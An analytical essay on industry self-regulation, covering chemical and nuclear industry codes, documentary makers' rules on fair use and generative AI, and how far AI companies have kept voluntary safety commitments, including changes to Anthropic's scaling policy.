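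The distributors' association could risk losing members because its code helped those who stayed win business. Under Responsible Care, manufacturers were supposed to check how their distributors handled chemicals. Distributors were tired of a separate audit from every supplier, so a single audit that suppliers accepted saved them trouble. Manufacturers had leverage because distributors depended on them for products. Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized chemical companies, in which researchers found that every company had begun auditing the carriers that moved its products and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short. The code clearly changed how manufacturers dealt with distributors, but it is unclear whether it prevented spills because, as Nash points out, nobody had yet compared the safety records of distributors inside and outside the scheme.

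### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) gives the fullest account of INPO. The title refers to the companies' belief that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

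INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, spends a couple of weeks watching operators work and looking for weaknesses, and INPO then rates the plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, which makes plant staff more willing to admit problems, but it shares them with the industry's chief executives at their annual meeting. The executive whose plant has the worst rating has to face colleagues whose own plants may suffer if that plant has an accident.

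A poor rating can also raise a company's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO ratings when it sets them. The insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO. Since federal rules require operators to insure their reactors, a company can't easily leave INPO as Northern & Shell left the Press Complaints Commission.

INPO didn't have to impose a penalty that might break antitrust law, because it could report a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown after its own inspection.

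Rees judged INPO highly successful, and it may well have been, but the evidence for its effect is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care. Every American nuclear operator joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make this point about industry programmes that nearly all firms adopt at once. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the companies had just seen what an accident could cost them. Plants could have become safer for any of these reasons.

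Critics of the industry give the regulator more of the credit. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a campaign group, says the NRC's interventions restored a good safety culture at several plants, though it accuses the agency of having a poor one itself. Lochbaum (2017) describes how managers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio repeatedly delayed cleaning and inspection of the reactor, citing cost and pressure to restart. Corrosion left a layer only a quarter of an inch thick to hold in the cooling water. Neither INPO nor the NRC caught the problem early, so having both didn't guarantee safety, even at a plant that knew it was under inspection.

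### Which differences mattered

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies | Every operator of a nuclear plant |
| Who checked | The company itself | INPO staff and people from other plants |
| Result of a poor assessment | Advice and pressure from other members | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible report to the NRC |
| Competition on price | Strong | Weak, because government regulated the utilities |

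The best evidence against Responsible Care concerns emissions, while INPO's reputation rests on preventing accidents. Responsible Care may have helped prevent accidents too, with no outside inspection and hardly any sanctions. That makes it less certain that self-regulation worked in the nuclear industry because of inspections and sanctions, as is usually concluded from this comparison. Accidents are expensive for the company in either industry, so part of INPO's success may come from asking companies to do something that was in their interest. Utilities facing weak price competition would also have had less to lose by spending on safety, since they could pass the cost on to their customers.

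The 2005 reform of Responsible Care is a reason to doubt that outside auditors alone have much effect. It provides little evidence about INPO's inspectors, who watch the work itself and whose ratings have consequences. Nobody has measured the separate effects of the chief executives' meeting and the insurance premiums, which would be hard because both apply to the whole industry.

There is better evidence about regulators. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to regulating themselves under an EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. These plants were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. Monitoring competitors matters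 because complying is less of a disadvantage when rivals comply too, as with engineers who refuse unsafe work.

Plants with a poor record were less likely to keep the commitment, and so were plants that had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. The first finding is discouraging for schemes that attract companies with a bad reputation. The second is relevant to codes that an industry writes to head off a law, as British newspapers did in 1991. A threatened company can sign without intending to change, but frequent inspections make it riskier to sign and do nothing.

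Short and Toffel's result also has a weakness, because regulators choose which plants to watch, and those plants may differ from others in ways the data don't record. But it compares many companies under different degrees of scrutiny, which isn't possible within the nuclear industry. The evidence for an active regulator is therefore stronger than for any other feature that sets INPO apart from Responsible Care. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care in Australia, similarly suggests that most companies may comply voluntarily only if somebody can force the rest to.

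## Documentary makers' rules on fair use and generative AI

American documentary makers need no licence and have no regulator, but they do need insurance. Broadcasters and distributors rarely take a film without an "errors and omissions" policy, which pays out if somebody sues over its content, such as for defamation or copyright infringement. An insurer can therefore keep a finished film off the air by refusing to cover it. Documentary makers have written one code on quoting other people's work and another on generative AI. Insurers accepted the code on quotation within two years. The code on AI dates from 2024. Many organisations have so far been willing to recommend it, but its writers have no way to enforce it.

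### A licence for every clip

Documentaries often have to show other people's work. A documentary about Hollywood's film ratings needs clips from the rated films, but the copyright owners can refuse permission or charge more than the budget allows. American law permits unlicensed quotation, under a doctrine called fair use, when it benefits society more than it harms the owner. Judges decide this case by case, mainly by asking whether the new work uses the material for a different purpose and takes an appropriate amount.

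By 2005 many documentary makers were afraid to rely on fair use. According to EFF, a digital rights group, filmmakers generally couldn't get insurance unless they licensed every snippet, and without insurance they had almost no chance of a cinema or television release. Lawrence Lessig, a Stanford law professor, told Insurance Journal (*Media professionals want to know*, 2007) that the threat of a lawsuit alone could "keep an important film on the shelf for years".

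In November 2005 the Association of Independent Video and Filmmakers and four other organisations published the *Documentary Filmmakers' Statement of Best Practices in Fair Use*. Two professors at American University, Patricia Aufderheide and the lawyer Peter Jaszi, ran the project. The Statement covers four common situations and sets limits for each.

| Use of copyrighted material | Example | Main limits |
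|---|---|---|
| Criticising the work itself | A film about advertising takes an advertisement apart | The clip must not become a substitute for the original |
| Illustrating an argument | Old feature films show how attitudes to race have changed | Clips are credited, no longer than necessary and from a range of sources |
| Recording it by accident | A television is on while a family talks in the kitchen | The filmmaker didn't ask for it, and it isn't the point of the scene |
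| Telling history | Footage of a famous speech | No substitute exists, and a licence is unavailable or too expensive for the film's budget |

These written rules could help a filmmaker in court, because judges consider what a field regards as normal practice when they decide what is fair. Newspapers, by contrast, can be penalised under negligence law for publishing high standards. Documentary makers also had a reason to set real limits, because they own copyrights themselves and a rule that let anyone take anything would have cost them money. The lawyers who fixed minimum fees had no such conflict, because every member gained from a higher price.

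### How insurers came to accept the code

In *Fair Use Put to Good Use*, a 2007 article for the International Documentary Association, Aufderheide described how insurers came to cover fair use claims. In the autumn of 2006, Jaszi, the insurance broker Debra Kozee and the head of the public television series P.O.V. arranged meetings with insurers. Kozee then approached them with Byron Hurt's film *Hip Hop: Beyond Beats and Rhymes*, which quotes a lot of music and video. Several were interested, provided that a lawyer gave a written opinion that the quotations were fair use. Jaszi wrote the opinion, which the Statement had made much easier to do, and AIG insured the film. Between January and May 2007, the four insurers that American documentary makers used most all announced that they would cover fair use claims.

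Media/Professional, one of the four insurers, had the most detailed terms. Stanford's Fair Use Project would defend certain films for free if they followed the Statement, so a filmmaker would have a lawyer before the film came out (Stanford CIS, 2007). Several Hollywood lawyers offered the same for a reduced fee. If the defence failed, Media/Professional would pay. It also wanted a complete list of the film's shots. EFF reported that a film certified as following the Statement would get a much cheaper policy. Chubb expected to accept opinions from a panel of more than 50 lawyers, according to lawyer Michael Donaldson's column for the International Documentary Association.

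These arrangements gave filmmakers strong reasons to keep to the limits. Suppose a film contains 30 clips that would cost $4,000 each to license. A lawyer charges $8,000 for an opinion and finds that 20 of them fit the Statement if the filmmaker shortens five. The filmmaker saves $80,000 in license fees, or $72,000 after paying the lawyer. C, what the filmmaker gives up by obeying, is a few seconds of footage. A lawyer reviews the claims before release, so p, the chance that somebody notices an overlong clip, is high. S could be the loss of the insurance, and with it the release. Medical journal editors had the same kind of power over unregistered trials, but they were asking researchers to do extra work, while the insurers were letting filmmakers save money.

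The offer of free legal defence may have mattered more to Media/Professional than the code did. But the other insurers accepted fair use claims with only a lawyer's opinion and no promise of a free defence. Competition probably helped, since each insurer could see its rivals offering the new cover. Chubb's Ken Goldstein told the trade magazine Rough Notes that fair use had existed for some time and that Media/Professional's move reaffirmed it. He also told Aufderheide that Chubb had always been willing in principle to consider such claims, and that since the Statement it had been willing to put this in writing. The Statement therefore seems to have led insurers to offer routinely what they had previously allowed only occasionally.

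### How much the fair use Statement changed

Most of the evidence comes from people who helped write the Statement, and their accounts of how insurers treated fair use before it differ. *Another Insurer for Fair Use*, a post by Aufderheide's own Center for Media & Social Impact, claims that filmmakers had been unable to get this insurance for years. Her 2007 article reports that insurers had accepted fair use claims case by case, after considerable negotiation. The article is probably closer to the truth, which would mean that insurers' practice changed less than the post suggests.

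The article also lists *This Film Is Not Yet Rated*, about Hollywood's ratings system, among the films that the public could never have seen without the Statement. But it screened at Sundance in January 2006, two months after the Statement came out and a year before the insurers' announcements, so its makers must have chosen most of their clips before the Statement existed. The Statement may still have reassured the cable channel IFC, which released the film and later built the code into its business. Hurt's film is a better example because Aufderheide can name the broker, the lawyer and the insurer and say what each did.

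In 2015 Aufderheide and Aram Sinnreich published a survey of 489 documentary filmmakers on how their attitudes to copyright and their use of it had changed. The survey is a much broader source than a list of successful films, but it relies on what filmmakers remember and choose to report, and those who had gained from fair use had more reason to answer. It also could not compare them with similar filmmakers in a world without the Statement.

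Aufderheide reports that filmmakers saved millions of dollars by using the Statement in negotiations, including $400,000 on IFC's *Wanderlust* alone. Copyright owners lost those fees, but viewers gained films criticising companies that probably would not have given permission.

The Statement changed what filmmakers did mostly by letting them do what they already wanted to do. Only its limits could hold anyone back. *Doc-makers get specific about copyright fair use*, an article in the public broadcasting trade paper Current, described a producer who used quick clips of Louis Armstrong without a licence and another who dropped plans for longer clips of Mae West because they would have required buying the footage. Nobody has counted such decisions. The limits could restrain only the few filmmakers who had been claiming fair use quietly and generously, since those who used to license everything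 now quote more freely than before.

### A photograph nobody took

Archival producers find, check and license the old photographs and footage in documentaries. In spring 2023, two of them, Rachel Antell and Jennifer Petrucelli, were working on a film that covered several centuries. The directors wanted photographs of a woman from the early 1900s. After a long search, the producers were confident that none existed, but they then saw a photograph of her in a cut of the film.

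In the Society of American Archivists' podcast *Archives in Context Season 9 Episode 6* (2026), Antell said that a film's directors had made a picture with generative AI. She and Petrucelli couldn't tell by looking that it was synthetic, and knew only because they had searched for a real one. When they asked how the film would disclose it, the directors didn't know and thought there was no regulation on this. In an earlier account in Nieman Lab's *Documentary filmmakers publish new AI ethics guidelines. Are news broadcasters next?* (2024), Antell recalled that directors had brought her several such images, and she compared the situation to the Wild West.

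Antell, Petrucelli and Stephanie Jenkins, a producer who works with the documentary maker Ken Burns, founded the Archival Producers Alliance. In November 2023 the Hollywood Reporter published the group's open letter, signed by more than 100 people. Nieman Lab reported that the letter alleged productions had pressed members to accept AI-generated newspaper clippings and "historical" pictures because these were quicker and cheaper than real ones.

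Seventeen members then met weekly from January to March 2024 to draft guidelines, and about 230 members could comment. Aufderheide explained to them how the fair use Statement was written, and later became the group's senior adviser. The drafters also took comments from lawyers, funders, editors, standards executives at the public broadcaster PBS and two underwriters at the insurer QBE. In September 2024 the Archival Producers Alliance published its *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries* at a film festival in Camden, Maine.

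The drafters had a financial interest in these rules. A director who can generate a photograph doesn't need to pay someone to find one, and Antell says that documentary makers already use archival producers less because money is short. Rules that favour real archives therefore protect the drafters' jobs as well as viewers. The optometrists' advertising bans show why that deserves suspicion. But those bans kept customers from learning about lower prices, while these guidelines would give viewers more information and don't stop directors from using AI.

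Archival producers also don't make the final decision; directors and producers do. An archival producer who objects to a fake photograph is in much the same position as an engineer whose manager wants a signature. She can cite the guidelines, which Burns and others endorsed, but the director can still overrule her.

### What the alliance asks of filmmakers

The alliance organised its advice under four principles: the value of primary sources, transparency, legal considerations, and the ethics of simulating real people. It defined generative AI as technology that creates images, video, audio or other media in response to a user's prompts, and left out software that only transcribes interviews or sorts footage.

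The case for primary sources is that someone made a real photograph at a particular time for a particular purpose, and historians can find out who and argue about the motive. A generated picture looks just as authoritative but has no author who can answer for it. It can also spread into other films and school materials, where nobody will know its origin. The alliance therefore encourages filmmakers to consider keeping a source's original form, such as leaving a black-and-white photograph in black and white, or to alert the audience if they change it. It also wants them to take as much care with generated scenes as with re-enactments by actors.

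Transparency starts inside the production. The alliance suggests a temporary watermark on synthetic material, so that an editor doesn't mistake it for the real thing. It also recommends a cue sheet, like the lists of music and archive footage that producers already deliver with a film. For each synthetic element the sheet records:

- where it appears in the film and what it shows
- the prompt, the date and the version of the software, with its terms and conditions
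- any reference image or recording, and who holds the copyright in it

For the picture of the woman from the early 1900s, the sheet would give the minute and second she appears, the directors' prompt, and any photograph they used as a model. A lawyer or broadcaster could then find the shot without recognising it as synthetic. But the sheet depends on the honesty of the people who fill it in. Someone who hides a fake photograph from viewers can also leave it off the sheet, and Antell's experience suggests that even a specialist might not notice.

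Filmmakers can disclose their use of generative AI to viewers in several ways, such as a caption, a distinctive frame around the image or a line of narration. The alliance advises against relying only on a notice at the start or end, because people watch excerpts. It asks for the most care when a film makes a real person say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event, or shows a realistic historical scene that never happened.

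The alliance recommends a thorough review by a lawyer who follows AI law, partly because an insurance policy may not cover the risks. It asks filmmakers who imitate a real person's face, body or voice to consider whether they have looked for genuine material, whether the person has consented, and how to take extra care if the person can't consent.

The guidelines do not cover retouching, restoration or increasing an image's resolution, which the alliance treats as minor alterations unless they change a source's meaning in a way that could mislead. The boundary is unclear in practice, because AI software that sharpens a blurred crowd may give people features that the camera never recorded. Whether that counts as restoration depends on whether anyone will treat those faces as evidence, and the alliance leaves that judgment to filmmakers.

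Most of the wording is advisory. The drafters "encourage", "suggest" and "recommend considering", and at their firmest they "strongly advise" filmmakers to tell audiences about AI. A director who considers keeping a photograph still, then animates it and alerts viewers, has fully complied. Most of the guidelines are therefore hard to breach, which gives them little depth in Downs and colleagues' sense. The advice to tell audiences is the exception, since a film either makes its synthetic material clear or doesn't.

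The drafters chose this approach deliberately. Jenkins said on the podcast that the group didn't have "the mechanism to be any sort of a body that could police this". Antell called the document a framework rather than a set of answers, partly because specific rules about the technology might have become outdated within two months. She also thought filmmakers accepted it because the group wasn't telling them what they couldn't do. Davis similarly argues of the software engineers' code that people will vote for more demanding advice when nobody can punish them under it.

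### Who could make filmmakers comply

A director who leaves out a label runs little risk unless a gatekeeper, such as a distributor, asks about it. Suppose she believes that labelling her generated scenes would spoil the mood and cut the film's sale price by $10,000. If she omits the labels, there is a 5% chance of discovery and a scandal that would cost her $100,000, for an expected loss of $5,000. She therefore leaves them out unless her scruples are worth at least the $5,000 difference. Now suppose a distributor makes labels a condition of its final payment of $300,000, and its checks would catch an omission half the time. The expected loss rises to $150,000, so she adds the labels.

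In PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, the Alliance's founders wrote that they hoped to see their principles in funders' application forms, broadcasters' delivery requirements, and the criteria for festivals and awards.

The guidelines have made the most definite progress with funders. Many foundations accept a common form, the Nonfiction Core Application, which the Sundance Institute and the International Documentary Association created. The two organisations asked the alliance to help write an AI addendum for the form's third version, and the form now directs applicants to the guidelines. A funder can ask about AI before a director has shot anything, when changing the plan is cheap. But a director may decide to generate a scene two years later in the editing room, and the makers of a film that a streaming company pays for may never fill in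 the form.

Endorsements came more easily, and by the launch dozens of organisations had signed, including the International Documentary Association and the Directors Guild of Canada, along with more than 50 filmmakers such as Burns, Rory Kennedy and Michael Moore. Endorsing the guidelines does not commit anyone to producing a cue sheet or using a label. It also attracts people who already agree, which is the selection problem von Stein found with treaties. Burns, for example, built his career on authentic archives and would presumably have kept using them without any guidelines. The founders also spoke at the Producers Guild of America while they were drafting, but a talk there does not mean the guild adopted the rules.

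PBS is the broadcaster closest to the alliance. It had not endorsed the guidelines when they came out, though the team behind P.O.V., which PBS broadcasts, had. In September 2023, a year before the alliance published anything, PBS sent producers a memo that called for marking all AI-generated content, and the alliance studied PBS's guidance while drafting. If a PBS documentary labels a synthetic image, PBS's own standards are probably the reason.

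News organisations have gone further with rules for their staff. In 2024 CBS News told Nieman Lab that it didn't allow AI to recreate historical events or replace archive footage, and that it used AI-generated content only in stories about AI. The alliance would permit AI re-creations if the audience knew about them. CBS can ban them because its journalists are employees, but an association of freelance researchers can't impose a ban on directors.

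Insurers made the fair use Statement work, but they have less reason to enforce the AI guidelines. An errors-and-omissions insurer loses money if a generated image copies someone's photograph or misuses a living person's likeness, so it has good reason to want the cue sheet, which would help it judge those risks. It loses nothing if viewers mistake a generated scene of a 1905 street for real footage, because nobody in the scene can sue. The part of the guidelines that protects the audience therefore needs a different enforcer, such as a broadcaster that worries about its reputation.

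Streaming companies could enforce the guidelines, since they pay for many documentaries and can refuse to accept a film. By September 2024 the alliance had sent its guidelines to Netflix, Amazon, Apple, National Geographic and Hulu. Netflix has public rules on generative AI, but *Animating the Archive* (2026), an article on the commentary site Token Runner, reports that Netflix leaves documentaries to "separate, specific guidance", which the site couldn't find. Filmmakers who work for Netflix may well face strict rules, but viewers can't hold the company to rules they haven't seen.

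None of this shows that films have changed. In April 2026 Antell and Jenkins reported about 100 endorsers, a talk almost every week and inclusion in university courses, and Jenkins thought people were using the guidelines more than at the launch. They gave no figures for films that had kept a cue sheet, labelled a shot or dropped a synthetic image because of the guidelines. Measuring that would require sampling documentaries from before and after September 2024 and finding out which contained synthetic material, including material the filmmakers never declared. Funders who use the new application form could at least compare what applicants promised with the films they delivered.

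### Ava DuVernay's "14th"

Ava DuVernay's well-known documentary *14th* tested one of the alliance's specific warnings in October 2026. The film is about the 14th Amendment to the American constitution, which guarantees citizenship to people born in the country. Its opening half uses photographs of Black Americans from Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War, and DuVernay animated some of the photographs with AI. The A.V. Club's *AI documentaries won't let the dead rest* (2026), by the critic Monica Castillo, describes two effects. Some photographs gain an illusion of depth, while in others, mostly of social clubs and schools, the people move.

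The alliance had warned about this technique two years earlier, saying that turning a photograph into a moving image "could imply that a moving image camera was at an event". It advised filmmakers to consider keeping the original form or else to alert the audience.

DuVernay defended the film in an interview quoted in The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI* (2026). "We didn't use it to fabricate a person," she said, nor to make an avatar or imitate someone's voice saying something they hadn't said. The photographs were in the public domain, and audiences had told the filmmakers that the animation brought them closer to the period. She had compared the effect to the stereoscope, an old device that makes paired photographs look three-dimensional.

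Her defence covers some of the alliance's concerns. She didn't invent a historical figure, and public domain photographs raise no copyright problem. The stereoscope is a fair comparison for the illusion of depth, since people in the 19th century looked at photographs that way. But her defence doesn't cover the moving faces. The camera recorded one instant, so the software had to invent the movement, and the alliance asks for extra care when a film makes a real person do something they did not do. A photograph's copyright status also doesn't show whether the people in it would have agreed.

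Token Runner suggests that DuVernay's defence relies on the alliance's exclusion of retouching and restoration. The guidelines give that defence little support, because their passage on changing a source's format uses the conversion of a photograph into a moving image as its example of what may mislead. The history of film gives her a better argument. Practical film cameras arrived around 1890, more than a decade after Reconstruction ended, so viewers who know that can't mistake the animation for footage. But many viewers won't know it, and they might expect to learn it from a documentary about history.

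The critics objected to more than possible deception. In *14th review*, Searles (2026) thought the animation served no narrative purpose and showed no respect for the people in the pictures. Castillo suggested that DuVernay could have staged the scenes with actors or left the photographs alone. Sight and Sound's *14th review* (2026) called the animation a "questionable" attempt to bring the images to life, and Adlakha (2026), in *'14th' Review*, also had doubts about how the film manipulates archival images. The alliance accepts an animated photograph if the audience knows what it is seeing, but a label wouldn't satisfy critics who find the technique disrespectful.

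It remains unclear whether the film tells its audience. Token Runner found no mention of a label in the reviews, trailer and press notes it had read by 28 October, but could not confirm whether the film has one. The Sight and Sound review of 25 November doesn't mention one either. Reviewers can leave out a caption or a line in the credits, so their silence doesn't show that the film has none. *14th* reached Netflix on 4 December, so viewers can now check it against the guidelines.

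DuVernay has talked openly about the animation at a festival press conference and in interviews, but many Netflix subscribers will watch the film without having read her comments. Releasing it without a label would go against the alliance's firmest advice. If it does carry a label, viewers won't be able to tell from the film whether the label came from the guidelines, Netflix's private rules or DuVernay's own judgement.

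The dispute also shows how small the penalty is. The New York Film Festival and AFI Fest both screened the film, and Netflix released it on schedule. The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay's follow-up constitutional documentary 14th is a slop-ridden mess* (2026) gave it a C-, but it criticized the structure and repetitive graphics as well as the AI. DuVernay may lose some viewers or awards over the animation, but nobody who could have stopped the release treated it as a reason to do so.

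### Films that told their viewers

Documentary makers argued about staged images long before AI. Nieman Lab says re-enactment kept Errol Morris's *The Thin Blue Line* out of the Academy Awards race in 1988. That penalty didn't end the practice, which the alliance now discusses as an ordinary filmmaking tool.

A closer precedent is *Roadrunner*, Morgan Neville's 2021 film about the chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain, who had died three years earlier. Neville used AI to imitate Bourdain's voice reading a few lines that Bourdain had written but never recorded. Viewers couldn't tell which lines these were, and many were angry when they learned about the imitation from Neville's interviews. The alliance didn't yet exist, so the case shows that the public could punish undisclosed AI use without a code, though a director who never mentioned it to a reporter would probably have escaped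 criticism.

David France took the opposite approach in *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020), about people helping gay men and lesbians escape persecution. He replaced the faces of those in danger with volunteers' faces and told viewers at the start that he had disguised people digitally. France had more reason to disclose than DuVernay or Neville, because the disguise was meant to protect people and viewers who knew this were likely to approve. He made the film four years before the guidelines came out, so it also shows that a conscientious director could disclose without them.

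People who animate old photographs can also disclose it. Token Runner describes a Google project with the Harley-Davidson Museum that lets viewers switch between the AI video and the original photograph. It also describes five animated history episodes that the BBC World Service said were made with generative AI. These are short online pieces, and a switch would be awkward in a cinema, but a feature film could show the still photograph for a few seconds before it moves. That would be easy for DuVernay to do and would meet the alliance's concern about format.

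Some directors disclose AI once and then want viewers to be unsure. One whom Cizek and anlen interviewed for the International Documentary Association's magazine said his film disclosed its use of AI only in the opening, and named Orson Welles's *F for Fake* as his inspiration. That is a reasonable choice for a film about fakery, and it gives fair warning to anyone who watches from the beginning. The alliance objects that excerpts circulate without the opening. If somebody posts ten seconds of a laughing class from the 1870s, viewers won't see the notice at the start of the film, but a caption inside the frame would usually still be there.

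## What AI companies have promised and what they have kept

Most of what AI companies promise to do happens out of public view, unlike a label on a documentary, which viewers can look for. Examples include testing a model before release and guarding its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. Since 2023 the companies have made many such promises. Researchers have scored some of them, and the companies have rewritten others.

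### Who asked for the promises

Governments asked for most of the promises that AI companies made jointly. In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Among other things, the companies agreed to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protect unreleased weights and report what their models can do. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

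The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by a summit in France the following February, and to set in them the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. This promise may be less demanding than it looks, because each company chooses its own level.

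The frameworks, known as frontier safety policies, set out the tests and safeguards a company will apply as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar ones by the time of the Seoul summit. In December 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such policies, including ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories. By that count, the other six signatories were ten months past the deadline, and nobody could penalise them.

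In September 2026 six AI companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that federal legislation could follow. But *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the terms as "police yourselves". Unlike the British newspapers that set up the Press Complaints Commission under threat of a statute, the AI companies signed with a government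 that had just told them it would rather not regulate.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They answered the questions for all 16 companies from what each had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 363, or 76%. Random answers would agree about half the time, so the wording left a lot of room for disagreement. The whole team then settled the differences by discussion.

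The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The table shows some of the individual questions.

| What the company had to show | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its model can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
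| It reports uses for which its model is unsuitable | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares information with the government | 2 |
| Its red-teaming covers every risk the commitment names | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best on promises to do what they would have done anyway. Every company described what its model could do, because that is also how it sells the model. All 16 got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. The two that shared information with the government, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed agreements letting a federal institute test their models.

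The scoring inflates some companies' results. Four of the 30 questions concern the marking of AI-generated images and sound, and a company whose models produce neither received all four points. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, scored 11 out of 30 (37%). Excluding those four questions, it would have scored 7 out of 26 (27%).

The scoring is probably unfair to some companies. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average was 17%. (The study also gives 22.9% in one place, but the average can't exceed 20.8% with eleven zeros and no full marks.) A zero means that the company published nothing that answered the study's questions. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to describe how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Some of the 16 also build few models of their own. Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept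 promises without publishing evidence.

Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments constrained a company, because it may already have been doing what it promised. OpenAI had outside experts attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised such testing. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the commitments mainly drew in companies already inclined to comply, as von Stein found with treaties. The six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. Membership may have helped them comply, or companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join.

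Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, showing what they did that they might not have done otherwise. The White House commitments did not require such a report.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies against a standard the institute sets. In the winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade among eight companies, a C+. A low grade doesn't mean a company broke a promise, because it may never have promised to meet that standard. The index is therefore better evidence of how little the companies have promised than of whether they have kept their promises.

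### Anthropic's promise to pause

Frontier safety policies are more specific than the White House commitments, and the companies keep dated versions, so readers can follow a promise over time. Anthropic's policy has the longest history. The 2023 version defined a series of safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Its central rule, quoted in PC Gamer, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

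Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of changes since the first version. The table lists the main changes, with some details from outside analysts.

| Version | Tightened or added | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research | Full assessments after six months of improvements to a model, instead of three; fixed safety margins in tests |
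| March 2025 | A threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | The promise to have tests for the next safety level ready in advance |
| May 2025 | | Protection of weights against sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Regular public risk reports and a public list of safety goals | The promise to pause; much stronger security for weights, which became advice to the whole industry |
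| April 2026 | An outside trust can ask for independent review of the risk reports | |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has cut something from a public risk report | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Anthropic gave reasons for most of these changes, saying that testing every three months had forced staff to test often instead of thoroughly, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. Both reasons are plausible, but the company narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first had to meet that standard. A policy doesn't constrain a company much if the company can amend it just before it has to comply, even if each amendment is sensible.

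The February 2026 rewrite was the biggest change. Anthropic said the old policy had worked in some respects. It had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and other companies had adopted similar policies. But it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove it was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it finished. Anthropic also said it couldn't meet the strongest security standards without help from governments.

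Its main argument was that if one careful company paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the formula C ≤ N + p × S, a company's C rises when its rivals don't comply, just as an engineer who refuses to sign loses her job if a colleague will sign instead. Engineers at least share a code, but AI companies had published separate policies with different thresholds, so no company could be confident that the rest would stop at the same point.

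A weakness in the argument is that Anthropic gave up the promise before it was tested. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it had not learned what it would lose by keeping the promise, or whether a pause by one leading company would persuade other companies or governments to act.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that the company thought the risks serious, and that a report admitting high risk will not cause the same reaction. They still came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first, because a company that expects a costly pause if it crosses a threshold has an incentive to deny crossing it. They also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really have paused, and preferred honesty about this to a promise it wouldn't keep.

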